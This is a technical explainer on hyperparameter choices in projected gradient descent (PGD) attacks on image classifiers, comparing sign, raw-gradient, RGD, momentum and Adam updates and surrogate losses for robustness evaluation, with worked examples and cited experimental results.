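# Hyperparameter choices in PGD attacks: optimizer, step size and surrogate loss

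## How a PGD attack works and what makes it stronger

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers use it mainly on image classifiers, to measure how robust a network is to deliberately chosen changes. They have to choose several settings, called hyperparameters, before running the attack. Poor settings miss errors that better ones would find, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

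### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that leads a model to a wrong answer, often a confident one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason why small changes are enough. In a linear model that computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m, an attacker can shift each value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by εmn, so the effect increases with n even though no value moves by more than ε. Even a small colour image has about three thousand values.

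The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the L-infinity norm, the usual one for images, ε limits how far each pixel value may move. For an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 allows each value to shift by up to 8 levels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

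PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most query the network and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker when testing, because robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less.

The same procedure is also used for defence, in adversarial training. An inner step searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put this method into its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Attack settings show their effect on networks trained this way, because almost any attack fools an ordinary network. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing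 Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three iterations per image to fool an undefended classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Why the attack needs a surrogate loss

A classifier gives each class a score, its logit, and answers with the class that scores highest. For an image x with correct class y, the attacker wants an allowed image x′ on which some other class comes out on top:

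maximise E(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where E(x′) = 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

E is the 0-1 error, and its gradient is useless for guiding the attack. Slightly changing a pixel of a correctly classified image almost always leaves the error at 0, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in. At the boundary between two classes, the error jumps from 0 to 1 and has no gradient.

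Attackers therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a function of the logits that rises gradually as the network's answer gets worse. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, require only that this function be "sub-differentiable", meaning that it can have corners but must still have a usable slope. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

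The point that maximises the surrogate loss may not be misclassified. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show this with an example that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two points. At point A the correct class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. At point B the correct class has 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51. Cross-entropy is about 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so an attacker who maximises it chooses A. But the network still classifies A correctly, so only B is an adversarial example.

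### The general procedure

Gowal and colleagues wrote down a loop that covers most PGD attacks in use:

1. Record the original image as the best point so far.
2. Start a run. The attack makes N runs in all, and every run after the first is a restart.
3. Choose the surrogate loss for this run. It may stay the same throughout or differ from run to run.
4. Initialise the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into an update direction.
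5. Pick a random starting point within the budget.
6. Repeat K times: compute the gradient of the surrogate loss at the current point, pass it through the optimizer, multiply the result by the step size, add it to the current point, and project.
7. After each of these updates, check the new point against the error that actually matters. If it does better than the best point so far, keep it.

In symbols, with L̂ for the surrogate loss and α(k) for the step size at iteration k, the sixth step is

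x(k) = Proj[ x(k−1) + α(k) · Opt( ∇L̂(x(k−1)) ) ].

Proj, the projection, replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. The update adds the gradient direction, so the procedure is strictly gradient ascent, although it is still called "descent".

Checking after each update whether the image fools the network affects the result, because an image that succeeds at iteration 12 may no longer do so at iteration 20. Many attack implementations return only the last point, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, and so lose any earlier successes. The check also lets the attack stop at the first success when the goal is the 0-1 error. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in the widely used libraries Foolbox, CleverHans and ART makes no such check and runs through all its iterations.

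Attackers restart PGD from different points because gradient ascent climbs to whichever peak is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual images and found many distinct peaks with very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better ones. Peaks with similar losses can still lie on different sides of a class boundary, though. On their adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one run of 40 steps left 93.2% of test images correctly classified. Twenty runs of 40 steps reduced that to 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps reduced it to 89.3%.

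The gain depends on combining the runs image by image. If two runs each fool the network on 10 images out of 100, with no overlap, together they find 20 errors, while either run alone finds only 10. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, also recommended keeping the strongest result for each image when combining different attacks. This is now ordinary practice. For instance, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measures robustness with 20 steps, random starts and three restarts, and keeps the worst case for each image.

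Besides the numbers of runs and steps, a PGD attack requires a choice of optimizer, surrogate loss and step-size schedule. Researchers have disagreed about how much these choices matter. Madry and colleagues reported that other hyperparameters did not significantly lower the accuracy of their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) considered the choice of optimizer far less important than using an iterative attack. Gowal and colleagues, however, found the customary settings (sign updates, cross-entropy and a fixed step of about a tenth of the budget) suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over a year.

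### One update on two pixels

An example image has two pixels, with brightness levels 100 and 3. The budget is 8/255, or 8 levels, and the step size is 2/255, or 2 levels. The first pixel may range from 92 to 108. The second may range from 0 to 11 rather than −5 to 11, because brightness cannot be negative.

Say the random start is (107, 1) and the gradient of the surrogate loss there is (0.30, −0.02). The usual optimizer under the L-infinity norm keeps only the signs, (+1, −1), so both pixels move by the full 2 levels even though one gradient value is fifteen times as large as the other in magnitude. The update gives (109, −1). Both values are out of range, so the projection moves each to the nearest permitted level, giving (108, 0).

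Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote this projection as a formula for each pixel:

new value = min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, x′ } },

where x is the original level and x′ the level after the update. For the first pixel that is min{255, 108, max{0, 92, 109}} = 108. If the signs stay the same at the next iteration, the update and the projection cancel out and the point stays in its corner. If the sign for the first pixel flips, the pixel moves back to 106.

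### Three well-known attacks as settings of the loop

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues runs the loop only once. It starts from the original image and moves every pixel by the whole budget. Kurakin and colleagues split the move into small steps and called this the basic iterative method. Mądry and colleagues added the random start, and their version is what most people now mean by PGD.

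| Attack | Optimizer | Surrogate loss | Step size | Start | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | sign | cross-entropy | the whole budget | original image | 1 |
| Basic iterative method | sign | cross-entropy | 1 level | original image | 10 for a budget of 8 levels |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 settings | sign | cross-entropy | 2 levels for a budget of 8 | random | 7 in training, 20 in the hardest test |

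All three attacks use the same optimizer and loss, so the improvements from one to the next came from smaller steps, more steps and a different starting point. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

### Attack strength and the upper bound

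Those percentages are measured values of robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images that it classifies correctly at every point within the budget. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so testers run an attack and report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, so the measured figure can be higher than the true robust accuracy. It cannot be lower, because each adversarial example proves that the network is not robust on that image.

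Gowal and colleagues call an attack stronger if it finds adversarial examples more often. If one attack leaves 47% of images correctly classified and another leaves 44%, the true robust accuracy is at most 44%, so the lower figure is the better estimate. This comparison is valid only if both attacks use the same network, test images, norm and budget, and if their examples stay within that budget. An attack with a faulty projection can exceed the budget and produce a very low but meaningless accuracy.

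For small networks, the exact value can sometimes be computed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, searched exhaustively around the test images of an MNIST classifier at a budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the rest. Across the networks they tried, their search found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack. For larger networks, verification methods that prove only some images safe give a lower bound, which can also be loose. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, raised the verified accuracy of five networks by 17% to 57.5% under the L2 norm (the Euclidean length of the change) just by tightening the method of proof.

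How much an attack overestimates robust accuracy varies a great deal from network to network. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a different attack to lower the measured accuracy of a CIFAR-10 defence from 75% to below 10%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 published classifiers and lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. But Doldo and colleagues find that on ImageNet, plain PGD with a fixed step typically comes within 1% of what a combination of attacks achieves with much more computation. The last two results are compatible because Croce and Hein were checking figures from the original papers, some of them for defences that turned out to be broken, whereas Doldo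 and colleagues worked with networks trained to be robust.

### Transfer to other networks

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one used to make it. An attacker without access to the target can run PGD on a substitute network, called a surrogate model, and try the results on the target. A white-box attack runs on the target itself, so it uses no surrogate model, only a surrogate loss in place of the 0-1 error.

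How well adversarial examples transfer depends heavily on how alike the two networks are. Seven-step PGD using the network's own gradients left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues 50.0% accurate. Examples made on an independently trained copy left it 64.2% accurate, and examples from a copy without adversarial training left it 86.0% accurate, slightly below its accuracy on clean images. Transfer results are also a poor guide to which settings make a white-box attack strong. In the white-box test, a 30-step attack on a margin-type loss left the network 46.8% accurate, about as strong as 20-step PGD on cross-entropy. When transferred from the independently trained copy, the margin-type attack left it 78.7% accurate, far above the 64.2% for seven-step PGD.

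### Gradient masking

Even a well-tuned attack can fail on a network whose gradients are uninformative. With this property, called gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist but the gradients do not point towards them. It can arise by accident or by design. Athalye and colleagues distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong because of non-differentiable or numerically unstable operations, gradients that fluctuate because the defence is random, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on such effects, and the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

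They also listed warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, a larger budget doesn't bring more successes, or an attack with no limit on its budget sometimes fails. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. SPSA was weaker on most models, as expected, but the comparison exposed masking in one classifier with a Laplace kernel. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a plot of the loss around an image was enough to raise suspicion because the surface was full of spikes. Switching off the defence's randomness removed most of them.

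Gradient masking in the network and a badly chosen step size in the attack both raise measured robust accuracy. The two also interact. Gowal and colleagues found that changing the step size during a run can recover some of the strength an attack loses to masked gradients.

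## Signed and raw gradients

Under the L-infinity norm, sign updates move every pixel equally far, however strongly the loss depends on each one. For a single small step, no other update raises the loss more. Moving every pixel equally far still looks wasteful, and several researchers have tried to do without the sign.

### Steepest ascent under different norms

Let g be the gradient of the surrogate loss at the current point and d a small change to the image. To first order, the loss grows by the sum of each gradient value times the change in its pixel:

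L̂(x + d) − L̂(x) ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ.

Suppose no pixel may change by more than a. Each term involves only one pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the best change is a·sign(g). This raises the loss by a(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), the L1 norm of the gradient multiplied by a. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) used this argument for adversarial examples, and *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) contains the same result for optimizers that train networks.

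The best step depends on the norm. If a limits the Euclidean length of the change d, the sum is largest when d points along the gradient, so the best change is a·g/‖g‖₂ and the gain is a‖g‖₂. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the whole allowance goes to the pixel with the largest gradient, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) explains. Attackers generally follow these rules. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) defines PGD with the sign of the gradient for L-infinity and the normalised gradient for L2.

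If the loss gradient at two pixels is (0.9, 0.1), a sign step moves both pixels by a and raises the loss by 0.9a + 0.1a = 1.0a, to first order. A raw-gradient step with the same largest move changes the pixels by a and a/9, which raises the loss by 0.9a + 0.011a = 0.911a. The raw gradient does better when the steps have equal L2 length. A step of length a along it raises the loss by 0.906a, while a sign step of that length moves each pixel by 0.707a and raises the loss by 0.707a.

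The raw direction does worse as the number of pixels grows, because the largest gradient value limits how far the step can move all the others. Suppose the 3,072 gradient values of a CIFAR-10 image followed a normal distribution. The largest would be about 3.7 standard deviations, while the average magnitude would be 0.8. To first order, a raw step would then increase the loss about a third as much as a sign step with the same maximum change.

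This argument applies only to a single small step. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step falls short of the best possible change by an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. A PGD attack takes many steps, and choosing the steepest direction at each one does not necessarily lead to the highest loss. An attacker using raw gradients can also take larger steps and let the projection cut them back. A large enough raw step from the original image pushes every pixel with a nonzero gradient to its limit, where FGSM would also put it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which rule works better over a whole run.

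### What the sign discards and what it protects against

The sign discards the relative sizes of the gradient values. In the two-pixel example, the sign step points 39 degrees away from the gradient. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that the sign allows only eight directions in two dimensions, including the four in which one pixel has a gradient of zero and does not change. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, analysed this difference in direction and replaced the sign with an update that corrects for it. Their untargeted black-box attacks outperformed sign-based ones by 9.5% on average. This result measures transfer to other networks and does not show whether the sign weakens a white-box attack.

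The sign also discards the overall size of the gradient, and here the loss of information helps. If an attacker multiplies the surrogate loss by a positive constant c, every gradient value is c times as large. The raw update becomes

α · ∇(cL̂) = (cα) · ∇L̂,

so doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the step size. The sign update does not change at all, and neither does the normalised gradient.

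The gradient's scale can also vary within a run. For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy equals the gradient of the margin (the wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit) multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.001 at p = 0.999 and 0.5 at the class boundary, 500 times as large. With a fixed step size, an attacker using raw cross-entropy gradients barely moves away from a confidently classified image and then takes far larger steps near the boundary. The gradients of the two losses have the same signs throughout.

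Gradient sizes vary even more between networks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the Euclidean length of the gradient over 3,200 ImageNet images averaged 28.7 for an ordinary network and 0.31 for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's standard deviation across images was 93.8, more than three times the average, so a raw step size that suits one image can be far too large or too small for another.

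This is why Gowal and colleagues found step sizes easier to tune with normalised gradients. They also found the sign more efficient on some networks with saturating activations such as the sigmoid, whose slope is close to zero for large inputs, which makes gradients tiny. Taking the sign doesn't help when rounding has turned a gradient value into exactly zero, because the pixel then doesn't move. And if a value is only rounding error, the sign still turns it into a full step.

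The sign of a gradient value g can also be written as g/√(g²), the value divided by its own magnitude. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses this form to connect PGD with adaptive optimizers, which instead divide by a term accumulated from past gradients. Adam, the best known of these optimizers, in effect applies a softened version of the sign rule.

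### Raw gradient descent

The most direct challenge to using the gradient's sign is *Rethinking PGD Attack*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023). They agree that removing the sign alone weakens PGD, but attribute this partly to the projection. Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a second, unprojected copy of the perturbation.

Write δ for the change to the image and clip(δ) for the same change with every value cut back to between −ε and ε. All three attacks compute the gradient g at the permitted point x + clip(δ). They differ in the update:

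- Sign PGD: δ ← clip(δ) + α · sign(g)
- Raw PGD: δ ← clip(δ) + α · g
- RGD: δ ← δ + α · g

Raw PGD is the projected gradient method of optimisation textbooks. Cevher (2024) remarks in his *Mathematics of Data* lectures that practitioners prefer to repeat FGSM steps, which is what the sign version does.

RGD stores δ unclipped, and clips only the final result and the copy on which it computes gradients. Suppose a pixel's budget is 8 levels and three successive raw updates are +20, −6 and −6. Raw PGD clips the first result to 8, then moves to 2 and then to −4, although the updates add up to +8. RGD stores 20, then 14, then 8, so the pixel's clipped value stays at the upper limit throughout.

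If δ starts at zero, its value in RGD is the step size times the sum of all gradients so far. For a pixel whose stored value lies beyond the budget, only the sign of that sum affects the image, while for other pixels the magnitude matters too. RGD needs memory for one more copy of δ. A possible drawback is that a pixel whose stored value has gone far past its limit needs many opposing updates before it moves back.

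RGD's step size still depends on the scale of the gradients. In the notes to their code, Yang and colleagues suggest a step size of around 100 for pixel values between 0 and 1, whereas sign PGD with a budget of 8/255 needs a few hundredths at most.

### The theorem and its limits

To explain why the sign usually wins, Yang and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₁ᵀ max(0, W₂x), and a squared-error loss, L = ½(f − y)². Let r be the error f − y before a step and r′ the error after it. The gain in loss is

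L′ − L = ½(r′² − r²) = ½(r′ − r)(r′ + r).

The first bracket is the change in the network's output. If the pixels change by Δ, it can be no larger than |w₁|ᵀ|W₂||Δ|, where the bars mean that every entry is replaced by its absolute value. The second bracket can be no larger than √2(√L′ + √L), because |r| = √(2L). Multiplying the two limits gives the theorem:

L′ − L ≤ (√2/2) · |w₁|ᵀ|W₂||Δ| · (√L′ + √L).

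The inequality only gives an upper bound on the gain, so it does not establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that a step gains more when it moves the pixels further or starts from a higher loss. The factor containing |Δ| is the same for a step and its exact reverse, even if one raises the loss and the other lowers it. The new loss L′ also appears on both sides, so the bound depends partly on the quantity it is meant to explain. The networks in the experiments are also much deeper than the one in the theorem, with losses computed over many classes.

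### The seven-step experiments

Yang and colleagues first compared the three attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The last column shows the average distance a pixel moved in the seventh step, in brightness levels.

| Attack | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the limit after 7 steps | Average move in step 7 |
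|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign PGD | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% | 0.8 |
| Raw PGD | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% | 1.2 |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% | 0.4 |

RGD was ahead at every step. Raw PGD began well, but sign PGD overtook it at the fourth step. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the larger moves of the sign rule, which carry more pixels to the edge of the budget. Their own measurements count against this explanation, because from the fourth step onwards pixels moved further under raw PGD than under sign PGD, yet raw PGD was the weaker attack. RGD, the strongest attack, moved pixels the least from the third step onwards. More likely, a minority of pixels with large gradients swing back and forth in raw PGD, while many with small gradients hardly leave their starting values.

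Part of the contrast between raw PGD and RGD comes from using the step size that worked best for each over seven steps. Both attacks started from the original image, where their formulas give the same update, so only a difference in step size can explain why they differed by 3.1 points after one step.

Yang and colleagues then ran the same comparison on robust networks from earlier papers, in 19 combinations of network, dataset and budget. RGD matched or beat sign PGD in all of them, by at most 1.15 percentage points. The median gap was 0.33 points, and 16 of the 19 gaps were below half a point. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network at a budget of 4/255, where robust accuracy was 29.00% under sign PGD and 27.85% under RGD. Plain raw PGD, which clips every step, was weaker than sign PGD in 15 combinations, by up to 4.9 points, and stronger in the other four.

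### Testing the claim

To make the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues repeated each attack with five random seeds and searched for a good step size for each method. Most of the gaps between methods are larger than the variation between seeds. For sign PGD they tried seven step sizes between 0.2 and 2 times the budget. For the raw methods they tried values from 1 to at least 30,000, each roughly three times the last. This wide range is a practical reason to use the sign, since a tester who picks a raw step size without a search could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

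Sign PGD started from a random point, while the other two attacks started from the original image. Starting all three from the original image kept their order the same and hardly changed the gaps between them. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network was then 43.27% for sign PGD, 44.49% for raw PGD and 42.88% for RGD.

The number of steps matters more. Yang and colleagues compared 5, 10 and 20 steps at a budget of 16/255 and found that RGD's advantage over sign PGD shrank as the number of steps grew. They then tested 100-step Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it goes, on 11 networks, replacing the first two steps with RGD steps. The runs that began with RGD were ahead by 0.6 to 3.0 points after two steps, but by only 0.00 to 0.33 points after 100. RGD evidently finds most of its adversarial examples sooner, so it is useful when computation is limited but adds very little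 to a 100-step attack.

The advantage also disappears on undefended networks. In a transfer experiment, Yang and colleagues ran ten-step attacks on such networks. On ImageNet at 8/255, sign PGD fooled the attacked network on 99.97% of images, RGD on 99.30% and raw PGD on 96.73%. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, the figures were 98.76%, 98.22% and 78.99%. The raw methods may fall behind here because gradient sizes vary widely in undefended networks, or because the step sizes were chosen to improve transfer. RGD's examples did transfer better, fooling a second undefended ImageNet network 59.42% of the time, against 54.52% for sign PGD.

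Yang and colleagues report their largest improvements for adversarial training. Networks trained on RGD examples were 1.7 to 16.8 points more accurate under attack than networks trained on sign PGD examples. The gains are partly due to weak baselines. One network trained with five-step sign PGD was only 29.32% accurate under attack, well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different architecture under a longer attack. Yang and colleagues tested the networks only with a ten-step sign attack, which is too weak to rule out gradient masking in the networks trained on RGD examples.

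No independent replication of RGD appears to have been published. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, repeats the claim that RGD consistently outperforms PGD but includes no new test of it. Its formula for RGD also describes a different method, which clips at every step, although RGD was designed to avoid that clipping, and divides the gradient by its largest value.

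### Unsigned gradients in longer runs

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* compares signed and unsigned updates over a longer run, without RGD's unclipped copy. In a 100-step attack on a robust ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255, sign updates left 54% accuracy and unsigned updates, rescaled to a suitable length, left 65%, so the extra steps did not by themselves make up for dropping the sign. Examples transferred from another network were slightly more effective than the unsigned attack, leaving 63.59%.

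The 11-point gap is much wider than any Yang and colleagues found on ImageNet, where tuned raw PGD came within 2.4 points of sign PGD even at the larger budget. The networks differ, but so does the tuning effort, since the 65% comes from a brief sanity check with no reported search for the best step size. A weakness of long sign-based runs is that pixels can oscillate around a good value. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues found that success rates sometimes fell sharply as the number of iterations grew.

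Researchers can also check results under different norms against each other. Zou and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct guesses. The classifier kept 69.05% accuracy under 250 steps of L2 PGD with normalised gradients at a radius of 2.0, but only 15.76% under 100 steps of L-infinity PGD with signed gradients at a budget of 8/255. They conclude that their training disrupts the detailed gradient information that the L2 attack relies on and that taking the sign discards. They acknowledge that adversarial examples still exist.

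A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74. Every adversarial example from the sign attack therefore also lies within the L2 attack's radius of 2.0, and the network's true robust accuracy at that radius is at most 15.76%. The L2 attack, which used normalised gradients, overestimated it by at least 53 points. The two attacks differed in more than the sign, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer, but it does show that following the steepest direction for a norm can still produce a very weak attack under that norm.

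## Momentum and Adam

The sign rule uses only the current gradient, so a pixel may keep swinging back and forth across its best value. Momentum and Adam, two techniques from network training, damp these swings by also using earlier gradients. Several researchers recommend them for PGD, but few have measured what they add to a white-box attack.

### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, gave the basic iterative method a memory. Their attack, MI-FGSM, computes

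m(k) = μ · m(k−1) + g(k) / ‖g(k)‖₁

x(k) = x(k−1) + α · sign(m(k)).

Here g(k) is the gradient of the surrogate loss at iteration k, and m is a running sum of gradients that starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum carries over. With μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method, and with μ = 1 all past gradients count equally.

Dividing by ‖g(k)‖₁, the L1 norm of the gradient, gives each iteration the same total weight. Otherwise an iteration with a gradient 500 times as large as the others would outweigh all of them in the sum. Dong and colleagues set α to the budget divided by the number of iterations, so the steps can't add up to more than the budget.

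Dong and colleagues tested the attack with and without momentum on four undefended ImageNet networks, using ten iterations and perturbations of up to 16 pixel levels. The white-box success rates were 100.0%, 99.9%, 99.5% and 98.5% with momentum, and 100.0%, 99.9%, 99.6% and 98.6% without it. Momentum did improve transfer. Examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, up from 22.8% without momentum. They chose μ = 1 because it gave the best transfer.

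*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* reports attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks at once, using their averaged logits. This harder test separates the basic iterative method from MI-FGSM, which a white-box test cannot do when both succeed almost every time. The basic iterative method fooled the three networks on 91.9%, 84.4% and 80.1% of images, and MI-FGSM on 97.5%, 95.7% and 93.1%. Part of this large gain may come from the small step size. With ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, a pixel reaches its limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction, so a pixel that moves back and forth ends up near its original value. Momentum has less to add when the attack takes larger steps and projects.

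### Adam's update rule

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed their optimizer for training networks on noisy gradients. It keeps two running averages for every pixel:

m(k) = β₁ · m(k−1) + (1 − β₁) · g(k)

v(k) = β₂ · v(k−1) + (1 − β₂) · g(k)²

m̂(k) = m(k) / (1 − β₁ᵏ)

v̂(k) = v(k) / (1 − β₂ᵏ)

x(k) = Proj[ x(k−1) + α · m̂(k) / (√v̂(k) + η) ].

The first average, m, tracks the gradient and acts as momentum. The second, v, tracks the squared gradient, so its square root measures how large the pixel's gradient has typically been. β₁ and β₂, which default to 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly past values lose weight in the averages. Both averages start at zero, so they would be too small at first without the divisions by 1 − β₁ᵏ and 1 − β₂ᵏ. The constant η, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba subtract the update because they minimise a loss, but an attacker adds it and then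 projects the result.

At the first iteration, m = (1 − β₁)g and v = (1 − β₂)g². The corrections cancel the factors in brackets, leaving m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so the pixel moves by

α · g / (|g| + η) ≈ α · sign(g).

For a gradient of 0.01, this differs from a full sign step by one part in a million. The difference is noticeable only when the gradient is close to η or smaller. A pixel with a gradient of 10⁻⁸ moves half a step, and one with a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ moves a hundredth of a step.

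The two rules part at the second iteration. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +1 and then −1. With the default settings,

m(2) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.01, so m̂(2) = −0.01 / 0.19 ≈ −0.053.

The squared gradient was 1 both times, so v̂(2) = 1 and Adam moves the pixel back by only 0.053 of a step, whereas the sign rule moves it back by a full step. If the gradient keeps alternating, Adam's moves settle at about 0.053 of a step in each direction.

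The table gives the second move for other gradients, in units of the step size. The momentum column assumes μ = 1 and a gradient with the same L1 norm at both iterations.

| Gradient at the pixel | Sign rule | Momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, then +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1, then −0.5 | −1 | +1 | +0.27 |
| +1, then −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| +1, then −2 | −1 | −1 | −0.37 |

Momentum can change which way a pixel moves, but the pixel still moves by the full step size or not at all. Adam also changes the length of the step, shortening it when a pixel's gradients are inconsistent across iterations. Kingma and Ba compare the ratio m̂/√v̂ to a signal-to-noise ratio and note that it usually shrinks near an optimum, so the steps shorten without a step-size schedule.

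Adam, like the sign rule and unlike raw gradient descent, discards consistent differences in gradient size between pixels. If one pixel's gradients are always ten times as large as another's, the two pixels still move equally far, because Adam scales each pixel's gradient only by that pixel's own gradient history. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant also leaves Adam's steps unchanged, apart from the effect of η.

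### Memory and projection

An optimizer that averages past gradients can keep a pixel at its projection limit after the gradient has changed sign. After a long series of gradients of +1, a pixel sits at its upper limit and Adam's average m is close to 1. If the gradient then changes to −1, m stays positive for six iterations and the pixel starts to move back only at the seventh, whereas under the sign rule it moves back at once.

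Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warned that clipping pixel values can work poorly with momentum because it unexpectedly changes the input to the next iteration. As an alternative, they wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the optimizer change w freely. They compared the two methods under Adam in an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a network. With their best loss, a margin-type loss, the average L2 size of the change on MNIST was 3.47 with the tanh formula and 3.41 with clipping, so clipping did no visible harm in these runs of 10,000 iterations.

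### The evidence for Adam

Carlini and Wagner tried standard gradient descent, momentum and Adam, and reported that all three found solutions of "identical" quality. They chose Adam because it converged much faster, but they give no figures for the three optimizers. If speed is the only difference, Adam helps a tester who can run only a few iterations and makes no difference when the attack runs for many.

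Uesato and colleagues also replaced the plain gradient update with Adam in their PGD attack. They say only that Adam "tends to converge faster for this problem" and give no measurements. In both papers the alternative to Adam was ordinary gradient descent rather than the sign rule, so neither shows that Adam beats the usual L-infinity attack.

Gowal and colleagues compared Adam with the sign of the gradient and found that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size, although the sign was more efficient on some networks with saturating activations. They base this on their experience with many networks and publish no results broken down by optimizer. They also ran a grid search over PGD settings, and their tuned attack left one CIFAR-10 network with 54.05% accuracy, compared with 56.53% on the public leaderboard. But the search also varied the loss and the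 step size, and the number of restarts differed, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from Adam. They cite Uesato and colleagues as having reached similar conclusions, but the two groups share members, and Uesato and colleagues mention only speed.

Adam's update rule makes the claim about step sizes plausible. Gowal and colleagues usually start Adam at a step size of 0.1 and later reduce it. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is more than three times a budget of 8/255, so the first step moves almost every pixel to one of its limits. A sign attack with a fixed step of 0.1 could then only jump from limit to limit. If a pixel's gradient alternates in sign, Adam would move the pixel by about 0.005 per step, or 1.3 brightness levels, which is small enough to search between the limits.

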